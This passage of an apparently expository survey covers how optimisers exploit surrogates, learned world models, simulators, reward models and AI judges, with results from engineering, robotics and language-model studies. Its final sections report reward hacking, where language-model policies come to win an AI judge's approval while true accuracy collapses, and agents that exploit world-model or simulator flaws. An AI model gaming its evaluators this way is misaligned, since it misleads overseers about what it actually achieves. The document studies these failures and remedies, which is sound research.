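The double bars stand for the size of a difference, and the angle brackets for a product that is zero when either side is zero. A search using the surrogate tries to make S(a) equal to u. If it succeeds, the first two terms on the right are zero, and the real result misses the goal by exactly the surrogate's error at a. The search cannot reduce that error because the quantity it minimises does not include it.

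Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, give this analysis and test it on fluid seeping through porous material. The goal was to recover how easily fluid passes through each part of the material from the pressure it produces. They trained a surrogate on 6,000 examples and tried several searches:

- Following the surrogate's slope from a random start gave a relative error of 0.876.
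- Following the slope from a start supplied by a generative network gave 0.134.
- Restricting the search to materials that a second network could generate, having learned what realistic ones look like, gave 0.023.
- A much slower method, which used a surrogate to sample many plausible materials instead of heading for a single best one, gave 0.038.

With the same surrogate, one search reached an error of 0.023 and another, from a random start, reached 0.876. The random start was itself unfamiliar, so that result mixes both kinds of failure. Searches that started from a generative network's output give clearer evidence. They reached an error of 0.134, while a network that proposed a material with no search afterwards had an error of 0.037. When each part of the material could take only two values, however, searching from a generated start did better than the direct proposal, with an error of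 0.013 against 0.035.

Chip designers encounter the problem when designing tiny coils and transformers for high-frequency radio circuits. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call it the "optimization illusion": a surrogate that is accurate on held-out designs predicts that an optimised design will meet its target almost perfectly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows it missing by a wide margin. They say this happens when the search leaves the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of what a circuit can do. Designers want to reach those limits, but there are few examples there because randomly chosen layouts tend to have middling performance. Song and colleagues don't report how often the illusion occurs.

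The gap between predicted and simulated performance at an optimum can have causes other than the search exploiting the surrogate's errors. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), several methods changed car shapes until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag, but CFD on 20 cars per method showed reductions of about 17% to 21%. The surrogate predicted only the drag from air pressure, while the simulation also included friction along the surface. If pressure made up 80% of a car's drag and friction stayed the same, a correctly predicted 30% reduction in pressure drag would reduce total drag by only 24%. Some of the methods with the largest reductions in CFD also produced shapes that were no longer valid cars, a failure that a drag score doesn't measure.

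In nearly all these studies, the "true" result is itself a simulation. XFoil and CFD approximate real airflow, so these studies measure how far a surrogate departs from its simulator, and a real wing could differ from both.

### Searches that found no large error

*ShapeBench* (2026) also tested NeuralFoil, the surrogate that produced the impossible glider wing. It used several search methods to look for airfoils with low drag across a range of flight conditions. For the four best methods, NeuralFoil and XFoil agreed to within 0.50% on the final designs, and XFoil ranked the methods in the same order.

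Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, had similar success with laser pulses that compress pellets of fusion fuel. Their surrogate, trained on a million simulations, had an average error of 1.4%. They used it to train networks that design a pulse for a desired outcome. The pulses from the two best networks missed the desired outcomes by 1.65% and 1.93% on the surrogate and by 2.01% and 2.07% in the real simulator, so their accuracy was only slightly worse than it had appeared.

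This search had less opportunity to go wrong than the airfoil searches because it aimed for outcomes that known pulses had already achieved in existing simulations, rather than for the highest possible score. The training also rewarded the networks for staying close to known pulses, and at first it rewarded nothing else.

### Trust regions

An engineer who can afford some real simulations can use them to keep the search close to where the surrogate works. A *trust region* is the area around the current design within which the optimiser is allowed to move. In each round it finds the best design in the region according to the surrogate, evaluates that design for real, and calculates

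ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

A common rule is to shrink the region if the ratio is below 1/4 and widen it if above 3/4. The optimiser moves to the new design only if that design is a sufficient improvement.

Take the line 3.33 + 6x again, with the search at x = 3, where the true score is 21. Suppose the region extends 4 units in each direction.

1. The line rises by 6 per unit, so the optimiser tries x = 7 and predicts an improvement of 24.
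2. The true score at x = 7 is 21, so the actual improvement is 0 and the ratio is 0. The optimiser stays at x = 3 and halves the region to 2 units.
3. It now tries x = 5 and predicts an improvement of 12. The true score is 25, so the actual improvement is 4 and the ratio is 1/3.
4. It moves to x = 5, keeps the region at 2 units and refits the surrogate with the new results.

This search found the best design using the same bad line that an unchecked search had followed to a score of 0. For Fan and colleagues' SUV, the ratio would be 0.0159/0.0256, or 0.62, which is high enough to accept the design but not to widen the region.

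Shrinking the region works because a suitable local model becomes more accurate in a smaller region. In the standard theory, the error in the model's score is at most a constant times the square of the region's radius, while the predicted improvement shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Halving the radius therefore halves the predicted improvement but quarters the limit on the error, so the improvement exceeds that limit once the region is small enough.

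Neural networks don't automatically meet this condition. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, fitted small networks to standard test functions in regions of different sizes. At a radius of 3.2, the error in the network's slope was typically 157% of the slope itself, so following it might not lead to improvement. At a radius of 0.01, the error was 5.5%, but the last sevenfold reduction in radius had only lowered it from 7.5%, because the network's training error limits how much a smaller region can help.

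### Expected improvement

A trust region searches near one good design. To look for better ones elsewhere, engineers use a surrogate that gives each design both a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which says how uncertain the prediction is. Let b be the best true score so far. The *expected improvement* is the average amount by which the design would beat b, counting zero whenever it fails to. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, then

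expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term increases with the predicted value, and the second increases with the uncertainty.

Suppose the best score so far is 10. Design A has a predicted score of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and design B has a predicted score of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is 0.50 for A and 0.57 for B, so the optimiser simulates B, even though B will probably turn out worse than the current best. It then adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses again.

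The method deliberately selects designs where the surrogate may be wrong. This is reasonable because it runs a real simulation of every design it selects, so an overrated design wastes one simulation and then corrects the surrogate. Underrated designs are harder to correct, because the optimiser may never simulate an excellent design that the surrogate rates as bad with a small σ. The method therefore depends on σ being large wherever the surrogate could be badly wrong.

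### Scoring unfamiliar designs low

Sometimes further tests are too expensive or too slow to run before the final choice, a setting called *offline optimisation*. Kim and colleagues point out that an optimiser should usually avoid uncertain designs in this setting, whereas one that can test its choices tries uncertain designs to learn from them. One way to avoid them is to subtract one standard deviation from each prediction, which gives design A a score of 10.4 and design B a score of 7.5. In reinforcement learning, the same idea is called *pessimism*.

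Yang and colleagues applied such a penalty in their airfoil study. They built a network with some randomness, ran it 16 times on each airfoil, and used the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. They then adjusted the spread so that the network's 90% confidence intervals contained 90% of the true values in the training data. The optimiser minimised the upper end of the interval for drag instead of the predicted drag.

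The true reductions rose from 12.7 to 26.9 counts for A1, from 16.0 to 22.7 for A2 and from 65.4 to 87.5 for A3. For A2 and A3, this is close to what the search with CFD alone achieved. The average prediction error for A3 fell from 27.5 to 7.2 counts. The new network was no more accurate than the old one on ordinary test airfoils, so better average accuracy can't explain the gain. However, it assigned high uncertainty to the earlier search's misleading designs for A3, and it could not have protected against them otherwise.

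It is also possible to build the caution into the surrogate's scores during training. In 2021 Trabucco and colleagues introduced *conservative objective models*, which work as follows:

1. Start from designs in the data and let a search improve them for a few steps according to the current surrogate.
2. Train the surrogate to fit the data while giving lower scores to the designs that the search found. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error on the data + α × (average score of the searched designs − average score of the designs in the data).
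3. Repeat with the new surrogate.

The training thus finds the designs that a later search would exploit and lowers their scores in advance. α sets the strength of this penalty, and the right value is hard to know without testing designs. In the straight-line example, suppose the search always reaches x = 10. The penalty changes the slope of the line from 6 to 6 − 6α. With α = 0.5 the line still rises, so the search ends at x = 10 as before, while with α = 1 the line is flat and no longer favours any design. A neural network is more flexible, because its score can keep rising near the data and fall further away. But if α is too large, the network will also underrate good designs just because they are new.

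### Proposing designs or replacing the real function

How much damage a bad surrogate does depends on how it is used. Bian and Xie tested this with 13 mathematical functions, each in three sizes and from three starting points, for 117 problems in total. Their basic method, which used no surrogate, estimated the slope by changing one variable at a time, which takes n + 1 evaluations for n variables. It solved 67 of the problems to high accuracy within a fixed number of evaluations.

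They then added a neural network in two ways. When the network only proposed new points, and the method kept a point only if evaluating the real function showed a sufficient improvement, the number of solved problems rose to 84. When the network's slope replaced the estimated slope, the method solved 65.

To test the effect of a poor surrogate, Bian and Xie trained the network on function values alone, without slopes. The share of its proposals that passed the check fell from 70% to 15%, but the method still solved 66 problems, one fewer than with no network. A bad proposal uses one evaluation, and the method then continues from where it was.

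Replacing the slope also caused only a small loss, two problems out of 67. But the network replaced only the slope, so the method still checked each step against real values of the function. None of the steps based on the network's slope passed, and the method returned to the ordinary estimate 678 times. The damage was much greater on one function with noise of about one part in a million, where replacement without the safeguard ended at a median value of 5.4 and the basic method reached 0.066 (lower is better). The airfoil searches are better evidence of what happens when a surrogate replaces the function entirely, because the optimiser had no real drag figures for five of the six speeds. It lost up to 44% of its predicted gain.

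A solver can also use a surrogate's answer as a first guess and correct it. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) describes airfoil searches in which a conventional solver improved each surrogate prediction before the optimiser used it. The optimiser's scores were closer to full CFD results than in searches that used the surrogate alone.

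Good proposals don't help every method. A stronger solver, which already built its own local model, solved 88 problems without Bian and Xie's network and 86 with it. Py-BOBYQA, an existing program that uses no neural network, solved 103.

The check on a network's proposals must also be reliable. Bian and Xie simulated a warehouse with random demand, where the cost of the same ordering policy varied by about 1.6% from one run to the next. The basic method compared single runs and could hardly ever confirm an improvement, so the typical search returned its starting policy, with or without a network's proposals. Changing how the method handled noisy results lowered the cost by 10.40 units, from a starting level of around 230, and the network's proposals did not lower it further.

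## Experiments with agents trained inside learned world models

A surrogate for a wing has to predict one result per design. A world model has a harder job, because an agent takes many actions in a row and each one changes the situation in which it must choose the next. Experiments with such models usually follow four steps:

1. Record what happens when some policy acts in the real environment.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action.
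3. Train a new policy inside the model, without the real environment.
4. Test the new policy in the real environment.

The usual measure of model exploitation is the gap between the new policy's score in the model and its score in reality. This measure is rough because a model can also be too easy or too hard for every policy, which does little harm. If the score in the model rises during training while the real score falls, that is stronger evidence of exploitation.

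### The *Doom* experiment of 2018

In the *Doom* task that Ha and Schmidhuber used, the score is the number of time steps the player survives the monsters' fireballs, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

The world model consisted of two neural networks. The first compressed each picture from the game into 64 numbers. The second, which had a memory of earlier steps, took those numbers and the agent's action and predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Once trained on the recordings of random play, the second network could run on its own predictions, without the game or its pictures. The two networks had about six million weights between them, while the agent had only 1,088, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted.

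The agent received the second network's memory as well as the 64 numbers. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to letting a player read the internal memory of the game engine. They think this access made it easier for the agent to find ways to exploit the model's flaws, such as the movements that kept fireballs from forming in the early runs.

They then trained agents at five settings of the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its predictions are, and tested each in 100 real games:

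| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At a temperature of 0.10, the agent was almost perfect in the model but no better than random in the game. At 1.15, it beat the best leaderboard entry and scored higher in the game than in the model.

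The two temperature settings with the highest scores in the model had the lowest scores in the real game. Choosing the temperature by the model's scores would have meant picking the worst of the five agents, so finding the best setting required testing in the real game.

### What the temperature changes

The second network predicts several possible outcomes and a probability for each. For example, a monster might shoot in one outcome and hold its fire in another. The program then draws one outcome at random. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It also widens or narrows the spread around each outcome.

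If the model gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting, the odds against a shot are 9 to 1. At a temperature of 0.10, the odds become 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. At 1.15, they are about 6.8 to 1, or a 13% chance of a shot.

This is why the monsters never fired at the lowest setting. The score of 193 isn't good evidence that a search will find rare flaws, because the agent didn't have to search for one. The early runs are better evidence, because in those runs the monsters did fire at agents that moved in other ways.

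Randomness also makes tricks less reliable. Suppose a trick works only if the model responds in a particular way 20 times in a row. If each response has a 99% chance, the trick works 82% of the time. If added noise lowers that chance to 80%, the trick works about 1% of the time, and the agent does better by learning to dodge. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a shorter account of the same experiment, concludes that training in a noisier model helps stop the agent from exploiting the model's flaws.

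Too much noise made the model so hard that the agent learned less. At a noise setting of 1.30, the agent's average score fell to 753, although its scores varied much less from game to game than at 1.15.

Some of the model's errors did no harm. It could not track the number of monsters in the room, yet agents trained in it at a temperature of 1.15 played the real game well, presumably because dodging works against any number of monsters.

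### How errors compound

A *rollout* is a series of predictions in which each one starts from the one before. An error in the first prediction therefore becomes part of the input to the second. Suppose every step adds a new error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the total is

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With δ = 0.01, the result depends heavily on L:

- If L = 0.9, old errors fade and the total never exceeds 0.1.
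- If L = 1, the total is 0.1 after 10 steps and 1 after 100.
- If L = 1.1, it is 0.16 after 10 steps, 11.6 after 50 and about 1,400 after 100.

If a ball is rolling to the bottom of a bowl, a small error in its starting position soon stops mattering, whereas a small error in balancing a pencil on its point grows until the pencil falls. Small errors often have large effects for robots that handle objects too, because a gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side may miss the object completely.

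Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured how errors grow in a model that predicts video of a robot arm. They replayed recorded actions in the model and compared its frames with the real ones, using a measure of visual difference that is zero for identical images. The difference was 0.047 for rollouts of 128 frames, 0.063 for 256 and 0.091 for 512. The errors grew more slowly than the rollout length, but nobody had optimised the recorded actions against the model.

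As a policy improves, it also reaches states that the recordings don't cover, where each new prediction is likely to be worse. Jiang and colleagues treat this shift as a second source of error, in addition to compounding errors.

### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

The simplest way to limit compounding errors is to keep rollouts short. MBPO, a method from 2019, starts each rollout from a state that occurred in the real environment and continues for only a short time. In the example with L = 1.1, ten rollouts of ten steps would each end with an error of 0.16, while a single rollout of 100 steps would end with an error of 1,400. To account for rewards beyond the last step, the agent uses a learned estimate, which can also be wrong.

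Another approach is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where the recordings are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so disagreement marks unfamiliar states. However, networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, which disagreement won't reveal.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use uncertainty to discourage the agent from leaving familiar states. MOPO subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. MOReL ends the rollout with a large penalty once the networks disagree by more than a set amount. Both are forms of pessimism, like the penalty in the airfoil study.

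Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, object that an agent trained this way gives up some of the benefit of having a model, which is that it can try things the recordings don't contain. They propose to repair the model instead. A person watches two imagined rollouts and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. If the model gives the two rollouts probabilities p and q, training treats

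p / (p + q)

as the chance that the person picks the first. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the model to make q larger relative to p.

People comparing rollouts have to be asked which one is more realistic, not which one is more successful. In one example, a rollout reaches the goal of a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. A person asked to pick the rollout that did better at the task might choose the first, which would reinforce the model's error.

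The model already predicts most randomly chosen rollouts well, so labeling them is mostly wasted effort. RENEW therefore starts more of its rollouts from states where the members of an ensemble disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on models of 10 × 10 mazes, with labels supplied by a program that used the true rules instead of by a person. The models initially predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. After 1,600 labels, accuracy was 93.2% with random selection and 97.2% with RENEW. In 20 × 20 mazes, the difference was smaller (93.2% with random selection and 94.9% with RENEW) and could be due to chance.

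Random selection made one model worse. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it raised the average error from 0.038 to 0.043 after 100,000 labels, while RENEW lowered the error to 0.026.

Preferences carry little information compared with recordings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million preference labels to train a model from scratch as well as they could with 1,000 recorded moves. They measured the accuracy of the models, not the scores of agents trained inside them, so the maze results don't show how much exploitation the repair prevents.

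### Robots trained in video models

By 2026 researchers were training robot policies inside models that generate video. Such a model takes recent camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. A separate network usually classifies the generated images as showing success or failure at the task. Researchers can then run thousands of practice attempts without wearing out a robot.

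In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) suspected that many errors in these models come from the training recordings. People who operate a robot to demonstrate a task mostly succeed, so the recordings contain few dropped or missed objects. When a policy then makes a bad grasp in the model, the generated video often shows a successful one.

The researchers let a robot arm collect recordings by itself. A language model that could see the table suggested tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and an existing robot policy attempted them. This produced 30 hours of recordings, some made overnight, with many slips, collisions and missed grasps. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on six hours of human demonstrations.

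Yin and colleagues checked the model by running 18 policies of varying skill both in it and on the real robot. Success rates in the model trained on robot play correlated at 0.88 with the real ones. Models trained on human recordings predicted the real rates less well.

Policies that had learned from five to ten demonstrations were then trained further inside the models. Training in the robot-play model raised real success rates by up to 65%. The model trained on demonstrations gave smaller gains and became unstable. When it failed to recognise a bad movement as a failure, the policy learned to repeat that movement, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

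In several runs with the weaker models, policies learned movements that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality. These policies often still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that some of the strange behaviour was a response to situations that occur only in the model, so it did not appear on the real robot. But when training went on for a long time, the success rate could keep rising in the model while it fell on the real robot. Yin and colleagues recommend testing on the real robot during training and stopping early, or keeping the policy close to its starting point.

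Each real success rate in these training experiments comes from 20 attempts. If a policy succeeds half the time, chance alone can easily move its measured rate by 20 percentage points in either direction. The general description, that gains in the model turned into real losses, is therefore more informative than the exact size of any one change.

### Keeping the model up to date

Jiang and colleagues tested two remedies for compounding errors and shifts in the policy's behaviour. First, they started some rollouts just before the point where the policy tended to fail, so that the model didn't have to predict everything leading up to it. Second, they paused partway through training, recorded the improved policy in the real environment and retrained the model on the new recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber had already suggested a similar loop for tasks harder than *Doom*.

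Most of the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, which played the part of the real environment. The policy was a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before reinforcement learning it had seen one demonstration per task and succeeded 40.5% of the time. Each method could then use 2,500 recorded attempts for each of four groups of tasks:

- Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO reached 44.6%.
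- WMPO, an earlier method that trains the policy inside a video model, reached 50.9%.
- WoVR reached 69.5%.

With this limited number of attempts, a policy trained in an imperfect model did better in LIBERO than one trained in LIBERO itself, because the model supplied far more practice.

To separate the effects of the two remedies, Jiang and colleagues removed one at a time on two of the task groups:

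| Version | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new attempts, rollouts only from the start | 79.7% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 new attempts, some rollouts from near a failure | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 recordings of the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7, so the source of the recordings mattered more than their number. But even the model without updates produced most of the gain.

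The training curves also show that, before the update, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update, the two rates were closer together. The LIBERO rate did not collapse, so exploitation here mainly made progress look better than it was.

The gains carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, the success rate over 90 attempts rose from 51% to 80%, compared with 64% for WMPO. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 16% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO.

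### Discounting doubtful predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the video model unchanged and trained a second network to detect bad predictions. It examines eight generated frames at a time, together with the robot's movements, and gives them a score H between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less reliable. The policy's reward then becomes

(1 − αH) × reward.

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success in the model counts for 85% of its usual value. The rule reduces the reward for false successes but can't restore reward that the model wrongly omits.

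In a small test of 50 clips, the detector agreed well with human reviewers. Given one clip that the reviewers had marked as unrealistic and one that they hadn't, it scored the unrealistic one as less reliable 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality gave the unrealistic clip a lower score only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

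On three groups of LIBERO tasks, average success rose from 48.7% before training to 60.9% without the detector and 63.7% with it. The detector raised success by 8.0 percentage points in one group and 2.6 in another, but lowered it by 2.4 in the third. With α = 1, the detector improved the third group as well, to 66.2% from 64.0% without it. However, Chen and colleagues found this value by comparing several settings on the same tasks, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated the result.

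On a physical robot, the original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, the version without the detector in 29 and the version with it in 32. A difference of five in 40 could easily be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary. The detector is also an approximate model, so longer training might lead the policy to bad predictions that the detector scores as reliable.

A world model's imagined futures can include a real danger that a small sample misses. For example, if a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may spill. If they spill in 2% of the model's imagined futures, someone who generates ten futures will see no spill 82% of the time. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the bad outcomes. Its video model turns random noise into a video, so the search adjusts the noise until a second model detects a spill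 or a collision. The search also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because an unrestricted search would exploit the video model's errors and produce unrealistic videos.

This raised the share of failures they caught from 54% to 94%. Choosing actions that avoided the predicted failures raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. The search can find only dangers that the model has learned, so it would not have helped in the *Doom* model whose monsters never fired.

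### A planner with a small gap

Some agents search a world model without exploiting it badly. In *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), the agent uses a model while acting. At each step, it plans a short series of actions in the model, carries out only the first, observes the real result and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

The planner starts with five action sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that raises the predicted reward fastest. One version plans 15 predictions ahead, so it uses the model 75 times per step. Two older planners that Spieler and Behnke compared it with use the model 120,000 times per step.

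Spieler and Behnke measured the difference between predicted and actual rewards on Acrobot, a simulated task in which the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum. They trained three agents and tested each ten times, and the differences were small. This version of their method had no penalty for uncertainty. They think the short horizon probably kept errors from building up, and that replanning may have corrected those that remained.

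The evidence is limited to one task, on which the agent averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so it may never have reached the states where a more successful agent would go wrong. In other tests, looking further ahead or spending longer improving the plans sometimes lowered the real score. Spieler and Behnke suggest that an inaccurate model may be the cause, especially over longer horizons.

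Penalties for uncertainty had mixed effects. Adding one to the planner TD-MPC2 lowered its scores on all three sets of tasks. We would expect this if the planner was exploiting the model very little, since the penalty would then mostly rule out good plans.

Several differences could explain why the *Doom* agent fared so much worse than this planner:

- The *Doom* agent trained on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps with no real observation after the start. The planner gets a new one at every step.
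- The *Doom* recordings came entirely from random play. Spieler and Behnke kept adding recordings of the improving agent.
- The evolutionary algorithm could keep refining a trick over many generations, while the planner makes one small improvement to each plan.

The robot studies support the first two explanations, because Jiang and colleagues varied the starting points and the recordings separately, and each affected the results. Yin and colleagues' long training runs support the third. The theorem on safe horizons also fits the first, since it allows less planning ahead when the model is less accurate. But nobody has varied all three in one task, so we can't say how much each contributes.

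### Exploits in hand-written simulators

Agents also exploit simulators whose rules programmers wrote by hand, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they rode on boxes. Even a simulator based on the correct laws of physics can be wrong, because it has to advance time in small steps.

Take a weight on a spring, with position x and speed v, in units where its energy is proportional to x² + v². A simple simulator updates it every h seconds by

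new x = x + h × v and new v = v − h × x.

Squaring the new values and adding them gives (1 + h²) × (x² + v²). The real spring's energy stays constant, but the simulated spring gains energy with every update. With h = 0.1, it gains 1% per update and has 2.7 times its original energy after 100 updates. A simulated robot rewarded for speed could exploit this by shaking a springy limb. A smaller h or a better update rule would fix the problem, but more training data would not.

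Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Researchers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. The simulator was working correctly, but the reward was flawed. After the researchers fixed the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

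LIBERO is a hand-written simulator too. A policy that does well there may be relying on errors in LIBERO's physics, which the video model could have learned from recordings of LIBERO. The tests on physical robots can reveal this, but they are much smaller. Chen and colleagues' robot made 40 attempts with each policy.

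## Experiments that train language models against reward models and AI judges

Robotics researchers can check a policy trained in a world model by running it on the robot. Human judgements of a chatbot are too expensive to collect throughout training, so researchers use a reward model or an AI judge instead. In these experiments, the chatbot trains only on that evaluator's score, while the researchers also score its outputs by a better standard that isn't used in training.

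The hidden standard may be an answer key, or a larger model that stands in for people. A larger model has biases of its own, but the curves can still be informative. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as

judge's score = true score + bias + noise.

As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a bias that is the same for every output can't make the hidden standard's score fall while the judge's score rises. That happens only if the gap between the two scores depends on what the policy writes and grows during training.

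### Small reward models trained to imitate a large one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

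With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for 100 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

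- best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d).

The number α is the gain per unit of distance early on, and β determines how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that gain. Both differ between the two methods. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks with a gain of 0.8 at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers, the gain is gone. Best-of-n always loses all its gain at twice the distance of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times that distance. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

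Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted the outcome well.

They connect α with the optimizer's curse. With normally distributed errors, the curse alone would not make the true score fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep preferring longer answers well past the point where length helps. They didn't test this interpretation separately.

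Larger reward models had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for a given size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. However, both peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

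Penalizing the divergence did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also warn against using the divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement.

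### How much optimisation the data can support

Some later methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs with these methods, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

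The missing rule for data came four years after the original experiment. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, first derived a limit on the true gain in a simplified setting. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the divergence that the policy may use, σ the standard deviation of true scores, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. If true scores are independent and normally distributed, the average gain is at most

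σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data part follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the question, and give no information about any other answer. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit, but collecting more data can.

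Aouad and colleagues then tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each one. This peak rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The square root fit clearly better than log M only for the larger reward models.

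With growth this slow, a small improvement takes much more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The result comes from choosing and reweighting answers sampled from a fixed policy, so it may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning, where the policy changes.

### AI judges on school mathematics

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing AI judges, because an answer key can supply the true score at no cost.

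In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Wang tested 12 combinations, with two to four runs of each. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right. The more strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", the higher the reward.

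Training used GRPO, in which the policy writes eight solutions to each problem and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Every few steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 other problems, using its most likely answer each time. The smaller policy initially solved 33% of these. The table shows the results after 150 steps with different judges.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Correct answers after training |
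|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations, whereas Gao and colleagues' policies improved a good deal before getting worse.

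To find out whether the judges were the problem, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points on a test of 500 problems, so it had missed a real improvement because of the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The short training run may have contributed as much as the judges to its failure to improve, but would not explain why its accuracy fell so far under the weakest judges.

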